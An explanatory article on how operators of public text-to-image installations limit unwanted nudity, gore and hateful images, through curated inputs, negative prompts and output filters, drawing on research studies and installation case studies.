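# Keeping explicit and hateful images out of public text-to-image installations: negative prompts, curated inputs and filters

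## Why image generators show explicit or hateful pictures nobody asked for

A public text-to-image installation is a screen, kiosk or campaign website where visitors make pictures with a text-to-image model, a program that produces a picture from a written description. Museums, science events and advertisers run these installations. A visitor types a description (the prompt), chooses from a menu or stands in front of a camera, and a new picture soon appears, often on a large display. Operators try to keep nudity, gore and hateful imagery off the display by restricting what visitors can supply, adding a negative prompt (a second text naming what to steer the image away from), filtering requests and finished pictures, and testing and supervising the installation.

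A user at home can delete an explicit or hateful picture and try again. In a public hall, bystanders have already seen it, perhaps including a school class, and the operator's name is on the wall next to it. Once a visitor has photographed it, nobody can take it back. Washington's Lottery withdrew a promotional website in 2024 after a visitor reported that it had produced a topless picture of her.

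The audience also changes what counts as a bad picture. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the needs of a professional artist with those of a four-year-old. The artist may find a nude in an oil painting perfectly acceptable, but the same image is a problem when a child is using the model. A public installation has to meet the child's standard, and most published measurements use a looser one.

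### From noise to picture

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which make an image by removing predicted noise from random noise over many steps. To train one, developers take captioned images, mix random noise into them and have a neural network estimate what they added, correcting the network after each attempt. Once it does this well, it can start from pure noise and arrive at an image that never existed:

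1. The software fills a canvas with random noise. A number called the seed fixes that noise, so the same seed with the same prompt and settings gives the same picture again.
2. The text encoder, a separate network, turns the prompt into a list of numbers that the image network can use.
3. The image network takes the noisy canvas and those numbers together and predicts which part of the canvas is noise.
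4. The software subtracts a small amount of the predicted noise and goes back to step 3, typically around 50 times, until a clean picture remains.

Most of the research described here was done on Stable Diffusion, a family of openly downloadable models. Stable Diffusion runs this loop on a compressed version of the image, then expands the result.

No step in the loop checks whether the picture is explicit or hateful. A prompt also leaves most of the picture open. "A woman on a beach" does not specify her age, pose or clothes, so the network fills those in from patterns in its training images.

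Whether a prompt produces an unsafe image can depend on the random seed. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran 256 prompts, most of them written to provoke, with 16 different seeds each on a model of their own. For 57% of the prompts no seed gave an unsafe image, for 2% every seed did, and for 40% the outcome depended on the seed. One harmless picture is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe. A prompt that gives an unsafe image with one seed in 16 will pass a single test 94% of the time, and if 100 visitors then type it, about six of them can expect an unsafe image.

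### Ordinary words with pornographic company

The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-2B-en, a set of 2.32 billion English image-caption pairs drawn from a larger web collection, LAION-5B. LAION-5B's creators labelled images that were probably inappropriate but kept them in the collection so that researchers could study them, and they advised against deploying models trained on the data without careful investigation. Stable Diffusion's developers kept the labelled images too. Some ordinary words appear on the web mostly beside pornography, and a model trained on web captions reproduces that association.

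Schramowski and colleagues measured how often Stable Diffusion produces nudity when the prompt doesn't explicitly ask for it. They used the prompt "[country] body" (such as "japanese body" or "nigerian body") for 50 countries, generated 100 images for each with the same seed and settings, and used an automatic classifier to detect exposed genitalia. They chose the wording because it is ambiguous. A web search for it might return charts comparing average body types or a national flag, and the model did produce comparison images for "u.s. american body". Across all 50 countries, 35% of the images were nude, and for Japan the figure was over 75%. Rates were much higher for European, Asian and Oceanic countries than for African and American ones.

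To see where this came from, the researchers also pulled the 100 images closest to each phrase from LAION-2B-en. For "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, against an average of 22% for the 50 countries. This correlation strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that the nudity came from the dataset. Few museum visitors will type "japanese body", and the experiment doesn't give a rate for "a Japanese woman reading". But it does show that a nationality, which no list of forbidden words would contain, could lead an early model to produce nudity. Researchers still use the phrase as a test, and *Beyond the Safety Tax* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes it among its nudity benchmarks.

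### The I2P benchmark and its two detectors

To measure the problem more widely, Schramowski and colleagues built Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a dataset that much of the later research relies on. They used 26 keywords and phrases to describe seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They entered each one into Lexica, a searchable collection of prompts that users had given to Stable Diffusion, and kept the prompts behind the top 250 results. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained, with an average length of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

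Lexica compares the search term with the pictures and ignores the wording of the prompts, so a search for "suffering" returns prompts whose images looked like suffering. This makes I2P useful for studying pictures nobody asked for. A standard toxicity scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, and prompt toxicity correlated only weakly with what the images showed. Stable Diffusion 1.4 nonetheless produced inappropriate images 39% of the time, ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. A negative prompt reduced the overall rate to 18%.

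I2P consists of prompts that had already produced images close to the search term, so the rate for ordinary visitors is far lower than 39%. I2P also covers its categories unevenly. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) counts 931 nudity-related prompts in the set, while the hate category comes from the single search word "hate" and so has at most 250 prompts.

Then there is the question of who decides that an image is inappropriate. In I2P two programs do, and an image counts if either one flags it:

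- **Q16** covers the broad range of inappropriate content. Its training images came with moral ratings from people in the United States, on a five-point scale from blameworthy to praiseworthy, and it flags images that resemble those with an average below 2.5. Those training images included almost no explicit nudity, so Q16 is weak on exactly that. It also errs on the strict side. Schramowski and colleagues put its false positives, harmless images that it flags, at roughly 9%.
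- **NudeNet** looks for nudity. The researchers counted only exposed genitalia and let otherwise provocative images through.

Under that second rule, a topless figure or a sexualised pose in underwear counts as clean unless Q16 flags it. An operator with children in the room would not accept either. I2P scores therefore overstate some kinds of problem and understate the mild nudity most likely to embarrass a museum.

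### What newer models do

All these results concern a model from 2022. Developers have since filtered their training data, which has helped somewhat. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, its developers removed sexual and nude images before training the image network but left the ready-made text encoder unchanged. Schramowski and colleagues found that the link between nationality and nudity was weaker in that version but still present.

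Later image generators still produce explicit pictures nobody asked for. For their 2026 conference paper, *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, de Groote and Riccio watched ten artists use Stable Diffusion 3 on a free website. An artist from New Zealand who asked for a Maori woman got bare shoulders and outfits that barely covered the body. Another asked for two gay men kissing and got nudity, while the prompt "two straight people kissing" produced clothed figures. A third asked for a gay man and got shirtless, muscular figures. He added that the man was walking down the street, then that he was "fully clothed", but the man appeared clothed only after the prompt put him in the mountains in winter.

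Ten artists are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the researchers had asked them to choose subjects they expected the model to misrepresent. The website may also have had its own settings. But visitors might innocently make the same requests, quite possibly about themselves, and the "fully clothed" failure suggests that adding a few words to the prompt may not solve the problem.

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a larger study, *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*. They generated 5,984 pictures of people from plain descriptions such as "a man with deep wrinkles", using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a model whose makers say they trained it only on images marked safe for work. Sixty women and non-binary people in the United Kingdom then rated 1,200 of the pictures on a six-point scale from safe to "not safe for work" (NSFW, the usual label for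 sexual and sometimes violent content). About 22% of the ratings were in the half of the scale nearer NSFW. The paper's abstract calls this "explicit content", which is too strong, since the question asked about nudity or sexualisation together and the raters agreed only moderately. That broader question is arguably the right one for a public screen, though. Ratings for the two models did not differ significantly, so training on "safe" images gave no visible advantage here. Raters gave higher NSFW ratings to pictures generated from descriptions with unflattering traits, such as a hooked nose or frizzy hair, than to those from neutral descriptions of women.

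Friedrich and colleagues found a much lower figure. They trained the same model several times on image sets that differed mainly in their share of unsafe pictures, from none to 9.6%. They then tested each version with 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts, which are likely to bring out unsafe images. On the safe prompts, every version produced about 1% unsafe images, regardless of the share in its training data. On the adversarial prompts, the rate rose with that share, from 18% to 29%.

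Ordinary prompts gave a rate of 1% in one study and 22% in another, partly because the studies measured different things. Friedrich and colleagues used an automatic classifier with a fixed policy, while Dinkar and colleagues had people judge sexualisation. Dinkar and colleagues also asked for a full-length photo of a person in every prompt, and the problem is concentrated in pictures of bodies. Friedrich and colleagues trained mostly on synthetic pictures with detailed captions, which may never have contained links like the one behind "japanese body". Most likely, most harmless requests are safe on a newer model, and the risk is concentrated in requests for people, especially those with words for ethnicity, sexuality and body type. On a screen showing a thousand pictures a day, a 1% rate would mean ten flagged pictures, although Friedrich and colleagues regard that rate as no more than classifier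 noise.

Their experiment also shows why better training data cannot eliminate unsafe images on its own. The model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of the full, mostly adversarial prompt set. Discarding every training image that any of four classifiers had flagged only lowered the rate to 13.6%. The researchers conclude that the network can combine individually harmless parts into an unsafe scene. A text encoder retrained to avoid unsafe content lowered the rate to 9.6%. Extra training on a small set of attractive, safe pictures raised it by almost nine percentage points. This matters to operators because many downloadable models have had this kind of extra training.

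Open models also don't refuse requests. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, sent explicit and violent prompts to ten popular Stable Diffusion models and met no refusals. On average, 35.5% of the resulting images were safe, and Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest share at 55%. Unlike the artists, the researchers asked for unsafe images, but their results mean that an operator who installs such a model has only the safeguards bundled with it and any the operator adds.

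### Nudity, gore and hate

So far "unsafe" has covered several kinds of image. Operators need to distinguish at least three, because a safeguard that works against one may do nothing against another. Nudity here means exposed or sexualised bodies. Gore means blood, wounds and mutilation; I2P has no category of that name and covers it under violence and shocking images. Hateful imagery demeans or threatens people as members of a group, through a symbol, a caricature or the way a scene portrays them.

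Meng and colleagues ran I2P on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without its built-in safety filter, which checks finished images, and on version 2.1, whose developers had censored the training data. These are the shares of images that the detectors judged unsafe:

| I2P category | Version 1.4, no safeguard | Version 1.4 with safety filter | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 23% | 8% | 15% |
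| Violence | 32% | 28% | 27% |
| Hate | 23% | 18% | 25% |

The filter removes about two thirds of the sexual images and hardly touches the violent ones. Censored training data helps with sexual content and does nothing for hate. (The starting figures are lower than those Schramowski and colleagues reported for the same model and benchmark, so it is safer to compare within a study than between studies.)

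Newer models show the same imbalance. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026 on their mostly adversarial prompts, and the share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. Nudity stayed flat, while hate and self-harm rose most steeply. They suggest that developers filter nudity more than other harmful content, but add that more capable and realistic models will score worse on such a test anyway. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) deliberately asked five open models for harmful pictures. Human judges found gore in 89% of the attempts, compared with 48% for sexual content and 46% for hate.

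Hateful images arise differently from sexual and violent ones. A network has to learn what a naked body or a wound looks like from its training images. In training experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, nudity and sexual content in the output closely tracked the share of unsafe training images, but hate showed no significant link to that share. Whether a scene humiliates someone depends on who is in it and what the viewer knows, and each part of the picture may be innocent. Sometimes the insult lies in who appears. For example, Schneider and Hagendorff found Black people in about a quarter of the gang-violence images, twice their share overall.

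Offensive images can also appear purely by accident. One of the artists in de Groote and Riccio's study wanted a respectful picture of an Islamic religious figure and, fearing a caricature, described only a silhouette on a dune holding a camel's reins. In one result, the figure held the camel's head in his hands. The artist saw this as a technical glitch, but also thought believers could take it as a reference to the battle of Karbala. A nudity detector would not catch an image like this.

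## Restricting what visitors can supply

Operators can write the prompts themselves instead of letting visitors type them. Many installations work this way, with visitors supplying a photo, a shadow or the turn of a knob. A source input is anything other than the operator's text that shapes the picture, such as an artwork, a pose or a menu choice.

Restricting what visitors can supply largely stops them from deliberately requesting offensive images. It does less to prevent offensive images that nobody requested, because the model still fills in whatever the input leaves open. But if visitors can make only a limited number of requests, the operator can at least test all of them before opening.

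From most to least open, the usual inputs are:

| Input | What the visitor decides | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Free typing | Everything in the prompt | Nothing |
| Typing within fixed styles | The subject | A choice of medium or look |
| Photo or live camera | Whatever is in front of the lens | Requests in words |
| Shadow | An outline | Words, faces, printed pictures |
| Body pose | The position of limbs and the number of people | Faces, clothes, props |
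| Menu or knobs | One option from a fixed set | Anything the operator has not listed |
| Gaze | Where the picture changes | Any say over what appears |

### Typed prompts

In *Artworks Reimagined*, Oppenlaender, Johnston and colleagues (2024) describe a stand they ran at the 2022 European Researchers' Night, a public science event that also draws school groups and parents with young children. Visitors typed prompts freely into Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E on two laptops, one of which fed a large public display. The researchers dropped the keyboard the following year for reasons unrelated to safety: onlookers could not see what anyone was typing and did not understand where the pictures came from, and typing shut out small children and people who knew no English. The paper does not report what visitors typed or whether anything offensive appeared.

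The Dalí Museum in St. Petersburg, Florida, let visitors type freely but restricted the style of the pictures. For its Dream Tapestry, which opened in late 2022, visitors described a dream on their phones and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 turned it into a picture. Each picture came in one of several styles from the museum's exhibition of dream paintings, according to Muse by Clios' *Dalí Meets DALL-E in This Dreamy A.I. Art Project*. The installation then joined six visitors' dreams into one image on a 12-foot screen. The museum also put the finished tapestries on its website, according to Artnet News' *DALL-E, the A.I. Art App, Is the Breakout Star*. One offensive dream could therefore have spoiled an image shared with five other visitors and stayed online.

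A fixed style changes how a picture looks but leaves the subject to the visitor. It may even add to the risk. The exhibition included work by Paul Delvaux, a painter best known for nude women in dreamlike settings, and a style modelled on his could bring nudity into a harmless dream. (The published accounts do not list the styles on offer.)

The Dalí Museum's press release, *DALL·E at The Dalí* (2023), its exhibit page, *Dream Tapestry*, and the press coverage don't mention a word list, a filter or staff approving pictures. OpenAI screened requests to DALL-E 2 at the time, so the dreams probably passed through at least that check. Whether the museum added its own, and how often anything was blocked, is undocumented. Visitors could type in any language, according to blooloop, a trade publication for visitor attractions, so a word list would have been hard to write.

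The installation turned more than 35,000 dreams into pictures in its first three months, or nearly 400 a day. Most were about nature, the universe and travel, according to the press release, which gives examples such as "flying kittens". The typical visitor therefore seems harmless, but operators also have to plan for the rare one who wants to cause trouble.

Ordinary requests could go slightly wrong too. In AP's *Dreams become reality at the Dalí Museum in St. Petersburg*, the reporter tried six dreams three times each. All three pictures of a moustached man working out near a petite blonde woman at the gym were "much creepier than my actual dream". The reporter doesn't describe anything explicit or make the same complaint about the other dreams.

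### Cameras and shadows

Visitors who supply a photo or live video instead of text can still put almost anything in front of the lens. Someone could wear a T-shirt with a slogan, hold up a phone showing pornography or take their clothes off. The generated image may also resemble the visitor, which makes any nudity far more serious, as in the Washington's Lottery case.

The risk then depends largely on what the operator's text does with the image. SensiLab's *Machine Dreaming* films people in the exhibition space and gradually turns their projected image into alien-like plant forms. Turning people into plants is probably safer than giving them new bodies and clothes, although the artists' stated aim was to make viewers feel related to the system.

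In *Shadowplay*, Lindley and Whitham (2024) describe an installation they brought to the Light Up Lancaster festival. Visitors cast shadows on a screen, a camera captures them, and Stable Diffusion combines each captured image with one or more of the operators' text prompts. Shadows carry less information than photographs, so a visitor's face and clothes mostly disappear, but a rude hand shape or a cardboard cut-out of a symbol would still be visible.

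Restricting the input also had an unintended effect on the pictures. In early experiments without text prompts, many of them looked like war photography. The designers suspected that the high-contrast, black-and-white images in the training data often show war, so they wrote prompts to steer the model away from it. At the first exhibition, visitors often stood directly in front of the camera, although the designers had told them only to cast shadows. If safety depends on the camera receiving only shadows, the layout of the room has to keep visitors themselves out of view.

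Visitors give up control over detail in exchange for speed. Shadowplay produces 12 images a second, or just over a million in 24 hours, the figure that Shambala Festival's *Shadowplay* (2025) advertises. No one can check images that fast. Each image lasts only a twelfth of a second, but a visitor who is filming can still capture it.

### Menus, knobs and gaze

A menu limits visitors to what the operator has listed. The operator still needs to test each item, because a harmless word can add things to the image that it doesn't name. Shadowplay's designers built another system in which people combined cards for musical instruments. In testing, the banjo and harp cards often added people to the picture, which created a risk of nudity.

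Knobs, like a menu, limit visitors to preset choices. *AI-generated art perceptions with GenFrame* (Kun, Freiberger and colleagues, 2024) describes a screen in an ornate gold frame that stood in the foyer of the Danish National Gallery for one day in August 2023. It always showed a portrait of "a girl". Visitors turned three 12-position knobs to set the painting style, the girl's mood and the guidance scale, which controls how closely the model follows its prompt. A switch fixed the seed or made it random. The model was standard Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the ControlNet add-on kept the face in the same position in every picture.

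With 12 styles and 12 moods, visitors could make only 144 different requests, and they could not ask for a different subject, including an obscene one. The fixed face probably also helped, since a portrait built around a face leaves less room for a body. However, Kun and colleagues wanted pictures that would make sense in a museum, and they do not discuss nudity or count unsuitable results.

GenFrame's three knobs have 12 positions each, giving 1,728 combinations. With one permanent seed, it could have shown only 1,728 pictures, few enough for staff to check in advance and remove any they disliked. Generating them all would take just over seven hours at about 15 seconds each. With random seeds, each combination can produce far too many pictures for staff to check them all.

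Kun (2023) considers and rejects this option in an earlier paper on the prototype, *Deploying Image Generation Models into Interactive Prototypes*. He argues that if every knob position led to one fixed result, the system "would simply reproduce pre-rendered outputs" and waste the model's ability to make endless new ones. The objection is fair for an artwork about AI. An operator with children in the room could compromise by fixing the guidance scale and approving ten seeds for each of the 144 requests. That makes 1,440 pictures, enough that few visitors would notice the repetition.

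The guidance knob is a poor choice for a public screen because the guidance scale also determines how strongly a negative prompt acts, so a visitor who turns it down weakens that safeguard. Visitors would hardly miss the knob, as Kun and colleagues found it the least interesting of the three knobs.

Limiting visitors to knobs can weaken their sense of having made something. Kun and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had used GenFrame. Many enjoyed playing with it, especially the mood knob, but many also felt held back. One said, "I do not feel like the artist because of the limited parameters", and another compared it to pressing a random button. Some suggested more knobs or a keyboard, which would have given them more freedom but made the pictures harder to check.

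Visions of Destruction, by the artist duo Varvara & Mar, gives visitors even less control. An eye tracker follows where someone looks on a computer-generated landscape (Canet Sola and Guljajeva, *Visions Of Destruction*, 2024). The software marks that area and has Stable Diffusion repaint it, using a prompt picked at random from a list the artists wrote. Mountains, rivers and forests become cities and polluted land. When nobody has looked for a few seconds, the landscape grows back.

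Visitors choose only where the damage happens, so they cannot steer the picture towards anything offensive. Landscapes are also a safer subject than people. The remaining risk comes from the artists' list and what the model adds, both of which the artists can test beforehand. The restriction suits a work about people unintentionally harming nature, but it would disappoint a visitor who came to make their own picture.

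### Artworks Reimagined

For the 2023 European Researchers' Night in Finland, Oppenlaender and colleagues wanted to give visitors more influence than GenFrame had without returning to typed input, so they used poses instead. Visitors chose one of 60 artworks on a touchscreen and posed in front of a camera, either on a public stage or in a private booth. The system then remade the artwork with figures in that pose. The researchers picked artworks without nudity or blood, 29 from the Finnish Golden Age, a period of national painting around 1900, and 31 from WikiArt, an online art collection.

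One group chose Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* because they wondered whether the system would turn them into humans or waves. Their picture came about like this:

1. When a countdown reached zero, the camera took a photo. A program called OpenPose located the visitors' joints and drew a simple skeleton for each person, without facial expressions or exact hand positions. The system stored the skeletons and not the photo.
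2. Another program extracted style features from Hokusai's print, so that the new picture would resemble it.
3. CLIP-Interrogator, a program that writes a prompt to match a given picture, produced a caption for the print. This caption served as the prompt.
4. The system added a negative prompt. The researchers had written it by hand, following common practice among people who use these models, and it was the same for every picture.
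5. Stable Diffusion 1.5 combined the four inputs and removed noise over 50 steps, with a guidance scale of 8.
6. Two more programs enlarged the picture and improved the faces.

The result showed two human figures in Hokusai's style. Other visitors who chose the same print got no people at all.

Visitors controlled only the choice of artwork and the skeletons. The skeletons kept slogans, props and bare skin from reaching the model and protected people's privacy, but they also meant the figures did not look like the people who had posed. Many participants had expected a likeness, and two young children cried when they could not recognise themselves. Adults mostly enjoyed the experience anyway. The 79 who gave interviews gave posing an average of 4.58 out of 5 for pleasantness. They seem to have minded the restrictions less than GenFrame's users did, although the two studies asked different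 questions.

### Where curation leaks

The installation made 172 pictures in six hours, 112 of them on the public stage. Oppenlaender and colleagues mention no explicit pictures and put all 172 in an online gallery. This is encouraging, especially with a model as prone to nudity as Stable Diffusion 1.5, but 172 pictures are too few to show that a system is safe. Even if none was explicit, the true rate of explicit pictures could be as high as 1.7% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

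It is also unclear how much each safeguard contributed. The researchers report that early tests confirmed that, without safeguards, the pictures could contain accidental nudity and other unsafe content, but they do not say how often. They credit the choice of artworks and the negative prompt, but never measured them separately. Running the same poses and artworks with and without the negative prompt would have shown its effect. Without that comparison, an operator who copies only one measure cannot know how much protection remains.

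Choosing artworks without nudity or blood does not exclude demeaning portrayals of a people or a religion, which are common enough in older art. A painting that curators consider suitable could also still lead to an explicit image, because the model receives only its style features and a caption written by a program. The caption for a painting of a clothed woman could contain words that Stable Diffusion associates with nudity, as it did with "japanese body". The paper does not mention anyone reviewing the captions.

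This gap is easy to close when the artworks are fixed. Sixty artworks need 60 captions, which an operator can write by hand or read before opening. It is much harder when visitors supply the picture that the program describes. In CVF Art's *Unreal Pareidolia -shadows-* (2023), visitors make shadows with toys and everyday objects. A model called BLIP-2 captions each shadow, and Stable Diffusion turns it into a picture. A new shadow can produce a new caption, so nobody can read them all in advance. The installation also displays the caption, so an offensive one would embarrass the operator even if the picture were harmless.

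Checking the captions does not control what the model adds. In Artworks Reimagined, 19 of the 79 participants interviewed (24.1%) got images with surprising elements that came from neither the artwork nor their pose. These included door frames, wooden sticks, animals and distant houses. One picture contained what looked like COVID face masks, another seemed to have turned a blonde woman into a bald man, and a third showed a man walking an apple like a dog. The additions alone clearly changed what the picture was about for about 8% of participants, and the additions and the pose together did so for another 16%.

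None of these additions was explicit, and most people found them entertaining. Some were unsettling even without nudity or gore. Participants described distorted hands and faces, and one group found their picture "scarier than we thought". The researchers advise others to embrace these surprises. But an unwanted bare chest arises in the same way as an apple on a leash, so an operator who welcomes surprises needs another way to stop the bad ones.

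The pose can also cause offence, whichever artworks are chosen. A skeleton without detailed hands can still show a Nazi salute, though not a raised middle finger, and the model would paint the person saluting in the style of a beloved national artwork. This is an inference, as the study reports no such pose, but participants did test the limits. One group posed as an "authoritarian evil power" to "scare people", and another participant explained a pose by saying that "nobody stopped us". Rejecting any skeleton with a straight raised arm might catch a salute, but it would also block people who are waving.

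Being watched may discourage such poses. One participant liked the private booth because people could "do crazier things" there. Oppenlaender and colleagues advise against a booth, mainly because most visitors preferred the public stage. Safety seems to be another good reason to leave it out.

More questionably, the researchers recommend that future installations show each picture as soon as it is ready, because visitors at the event had to queue for their results. Without a reliable automatic check, this removes the last chance for staff to hold a picture back. At the event, visitors saw their picture only at the end of the interview, and research assistants used the arrow keys to move through new pictures on the display. The paper does not say that the assistants checked pictures first, but the set-up would have allowed it.

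## How a negative prompt changes the image

The negative prompt in Artworks Reimagined worked through classifier-free guidance, a sampling rule that makes pictures follow their prompts more closely. At each step the image network predicts the noise on the canvas twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty text. The software then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

guided prediction = empty-prompt prediction + *s* × (prompt prediction − empty-prompt prediction)

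The multiplier *s* is the guidance scale, which was 8 in Artworks Reimagined. (Some papers count it from 0, so their 7 is the same as 8 here.)

As Guo and Du recount in *VSF* (2025), users of these models discovered that they could put a description of something unwanted where the empty text had been. This negative prompt replaces the empty one in both places:

guided prediction = negative-prompt prediction + *s* × (prompt prediction − negative-prompt prediction)

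Nothing else in the loop changes. The network was already making two predictions per step, so a negative prompt costs no extra time.

### A worked example

Suppose one number in each prediction showed how strongly it pulls the picture towards nudity. (Real predictions consist of thousands of numbers, and no single one stands for nudity.) The empty prompt gives 0.1, because some of the training images were nudes. "A woman on a beach" gives 0.3 and "nudity" gives 0.9. With a guidance scale of 8, the results are:

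- **With the empty prompt:** 0.1 + 8 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.7
- **With "nudity" as the negative prompt:** 0.9 + 8 × (0.3 − 0.9) = −3.9

Without a negative prompt, guidance turns a mild association with nudity into a strong one. With it, the same prompt leads away from nudity.

But the formula only steers the image; it doesn't check for nudity or set a limit on it. If a visitor asks for a nude and the prompt gives 0.9, the same as the negative prompt, the difference is zero and the result is 0.9. This is much less than the 6.5 the empty prompt would have produced, but it still points towards nudity. A more explicit request that gives 1.0 ends up at 1.7, the same as the beach prompt with no negative prompt.

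The guidance scale changes the beach example as follows:

| Guidance scale | With the empty prompt | With "nudity" as the negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 8 | 1.7 | −3.9 |
| 15 | 3.1 | −8.1 |

At a guidance scale of 1, the negative prompt cancels out of the formula and has no effect. A higher scale suppresses nudity more strongly, but it also exaggerates every other difference between the two predictions. Images become less varied, their colours oversaturate and eventually they become incoherent.

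Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, show this trade-off with a related form of guidance. They asked for an elegant dress fluttering under the sea, with "woman" as the negative prompt. As they raised the guidance scale, the woman gradually disappeared, leaving the dress floating alone. In a picture of a wolf, raising the scale first sharpened the details and then distorted them. Automatic scores for image quality peaked at moderate scales.

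### When it takes effect

A negative prompt takes effect later in sampling than the main prompt. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps and mapped where in the picture each word had the most influence at each step. The influence of "glasses" settled on a woman's head within the first four steps when the word was in the main prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The network makes its two predictions separately and the software combines them only in the subtraction, so the negative prompt has nowhere to remove glasses from until the main prompt has produced something like a face.

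The researchers repeated the measurement with ten pairs of prompts and ten seeds. Nouns in the negative prompt had the most influence around step 5. The influence of adjectives such as "ugly" levelled off around step 10, once there was an object for them to describe.

Ban and colleagues suggest that the negative prompt removes an object once its prediction contains the same object in the same place as the main prediction, so that subtracting it erases the object. In one of their examples, the negative prompt's influence reached a potted plant between steps 4 and 7, and the plant disappeared. In another, it did not reach the right corner until step 8, when the object was almost complete, and only fine details changed.

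Using a negative prompt only at the start can add the object it was meant to keep out. When the researchers applied "glasses" for the first three steps and then dropped it, glasses appeared in a picture that had none without the negative prompt. They did not appear when the negative prompt stayed on. The researchers' explanation is that subtracting glasses from a nearly blank canvas leaves a glasses-shaped trace, which the network's main prediction begins to fill in. Because predictions change little from one step to the next, the glasses continue to form after the negative prompt is dropped.

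Ban and colleagues recommend applying the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15, which leaves more of the original picture intact. They tested this on captions from six datasets, trying to remove objects that had appeared in the first version of each picture. As judged by GPT-4V, an AI model, the shorter window removed the object in about 54% of cases and using every step removed it in 63%. (The caption above these figures swaps the two, but the paper's ratios fit only this reading.) The shorter window suits picture editing, but the operator of a public screen would rather have a changed background than a missed nude, so the negative prompt should stay on for every step.

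Even then, more than a third of the objects remained in the images. They were everyday objects, and the captions had probably mentioned many of them, so the figure doesn't predict how often accidental nudity would remain.

Starting the negative prompt after step 11 removed nothing, because the shapes in the picture were already fixed. In installations that start from a camera image with some noise added and skip the early steps, the negative prompt may therefore come too late to remove anything already in the image.

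### Varying the strength from step to step

Ordinary negative prompts push with the same guidance scale at every step, whether or not the picture is heading towards the unwanted content. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* that this is a basic flaw. While a pull towards the prompt should be strongest when the picture is far from matching it, a push away from nudity should be strongest when the picture is close to nudity and should vanish when it isn't.

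Dynamic Negative Guidance estimates the probability *p* that the picture is turning into the unwanted thing, and multiplies the negative prompt's base strength by *p* / (1 − *p*). If *p* is 1%, the resulting strength is about a hundredth of the base. At 50% it equals the base, and at 90% it is nine times the base.

After each step, the software updates *p* by comparing the new canvas with two network predictions, one made with the negative prompt and one without it. If the canvas is closer to the prediction made with the negative prompt, *p* rises. *p* starts low, so the push is weak in the early steps, where Ban and colleagues found that negative prompts damage the layout most. The steps at which the push was strongest varied with the prompt and the individual picture.

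The researchers first tested the method on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, by trying to stop a model from producing one class. When they removed nearly all of the unwanted class, their method reduced the quality and variety of the other pictures less than ordinary negative prompts or Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method that varies the strength by a different rule.

They then tried five prompts on Stable Diffusion 2. For "English breakfast", both the ordinary and the dynamic version could remove the egg. With an unrelated negative prompt about a skyline, the ordinary version still changed the breakfast, including a tea cup, while the dynamic version left it almost unchanged. This matters if an operator adds the same negative prompt to every picture, because most visitors' requests have nothing to do with nudity or gore. But the researchers did not measure how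 often the unwanted object disappeared in these tests, so their results don't show that the method would make a public screen safer.

### Why fast models ignore a negative prompt

Installations tend to need fast models. Shadowplay generates 12 images a second, so it can hardly run 50 steps for each one. Developers make a model faster by training it to do in one to eight steps what originally took dozens. These few-step models generally run without classifier-free guidance and make only one prediction per step, so there is no second prediction for a negative prompt to replace. The software may still show a negative prompt box but ignore what the operator types in it.

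Some slower models don't support this guidance either. Chen and colleagues note that FLUX.1 [dev], an open model by the German company Black Forest Labs, takes 25 steps and lacks it.

Turning on guidance in a few-step model usually ruins the image. In a model with many steps, each step changes the image only slightly, so the predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt stay similar and their difference is meaningful. A few-step model jumps most of the way to a finished image at once, so the two prompts lead to quite different images, and subtracting one from the other produces artefacts.

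Guo and Du used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo at four steps to generate a Canadian winter landscape, with "lake" in the negative prompt. The lake stayed and the trees became badly oversaturated. They also report that with too few steps, a picture can mix features from the positive and negative prompts. An operator who lists nudity and blood in the negative prompt could therefore get a worse result than with no negative prompt, because those features could appear in the picture.

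Two methods from 2025 make negative prompts work again in fast models without retraining the models. Both work in the network's attention layers, where each part of the picture draws information from the words of the prompt.

**Normalized Attention Guidance**, by Chen and colleagues, has three steps:

1. It calculates what each part of the picture draws from the main prompt and from the negative prompt, then pushes the first away from the second.
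2. It limits how large the result can become, because an oversized value would disrupt the layers that follow.
3. It blends the result with the original values from the main prompt, which pulls it back towards what the network can handle.

The paper shows the method removing glasses and a tiger from pictures made in four steps. But its main measurements use "Low resolution, blurry" as the negative prompt, so they show that the method improves image quality but give little evidence of how well it removes unwanted content. Chen and colleagues also report that the method sometimes fails to suppress a concept fully, and that too high a scale can still break up the picture.

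**Value Sign Flip**, by Guo and Du, puts the words of both prompts into the same attention calculation but reverses the sign of the negative prompt's contribution. When part of the picture starts to resemble the negative prompt, that part draws more on the negative words, and their reversed signal cancels the resemblance, which Guo and Du compare to noise-cancelling headphones. The strength of the cancellation therefore varies at each step and across the picture. In an example with "umbrella" as the negative prompt, it was strongest above people's heads.

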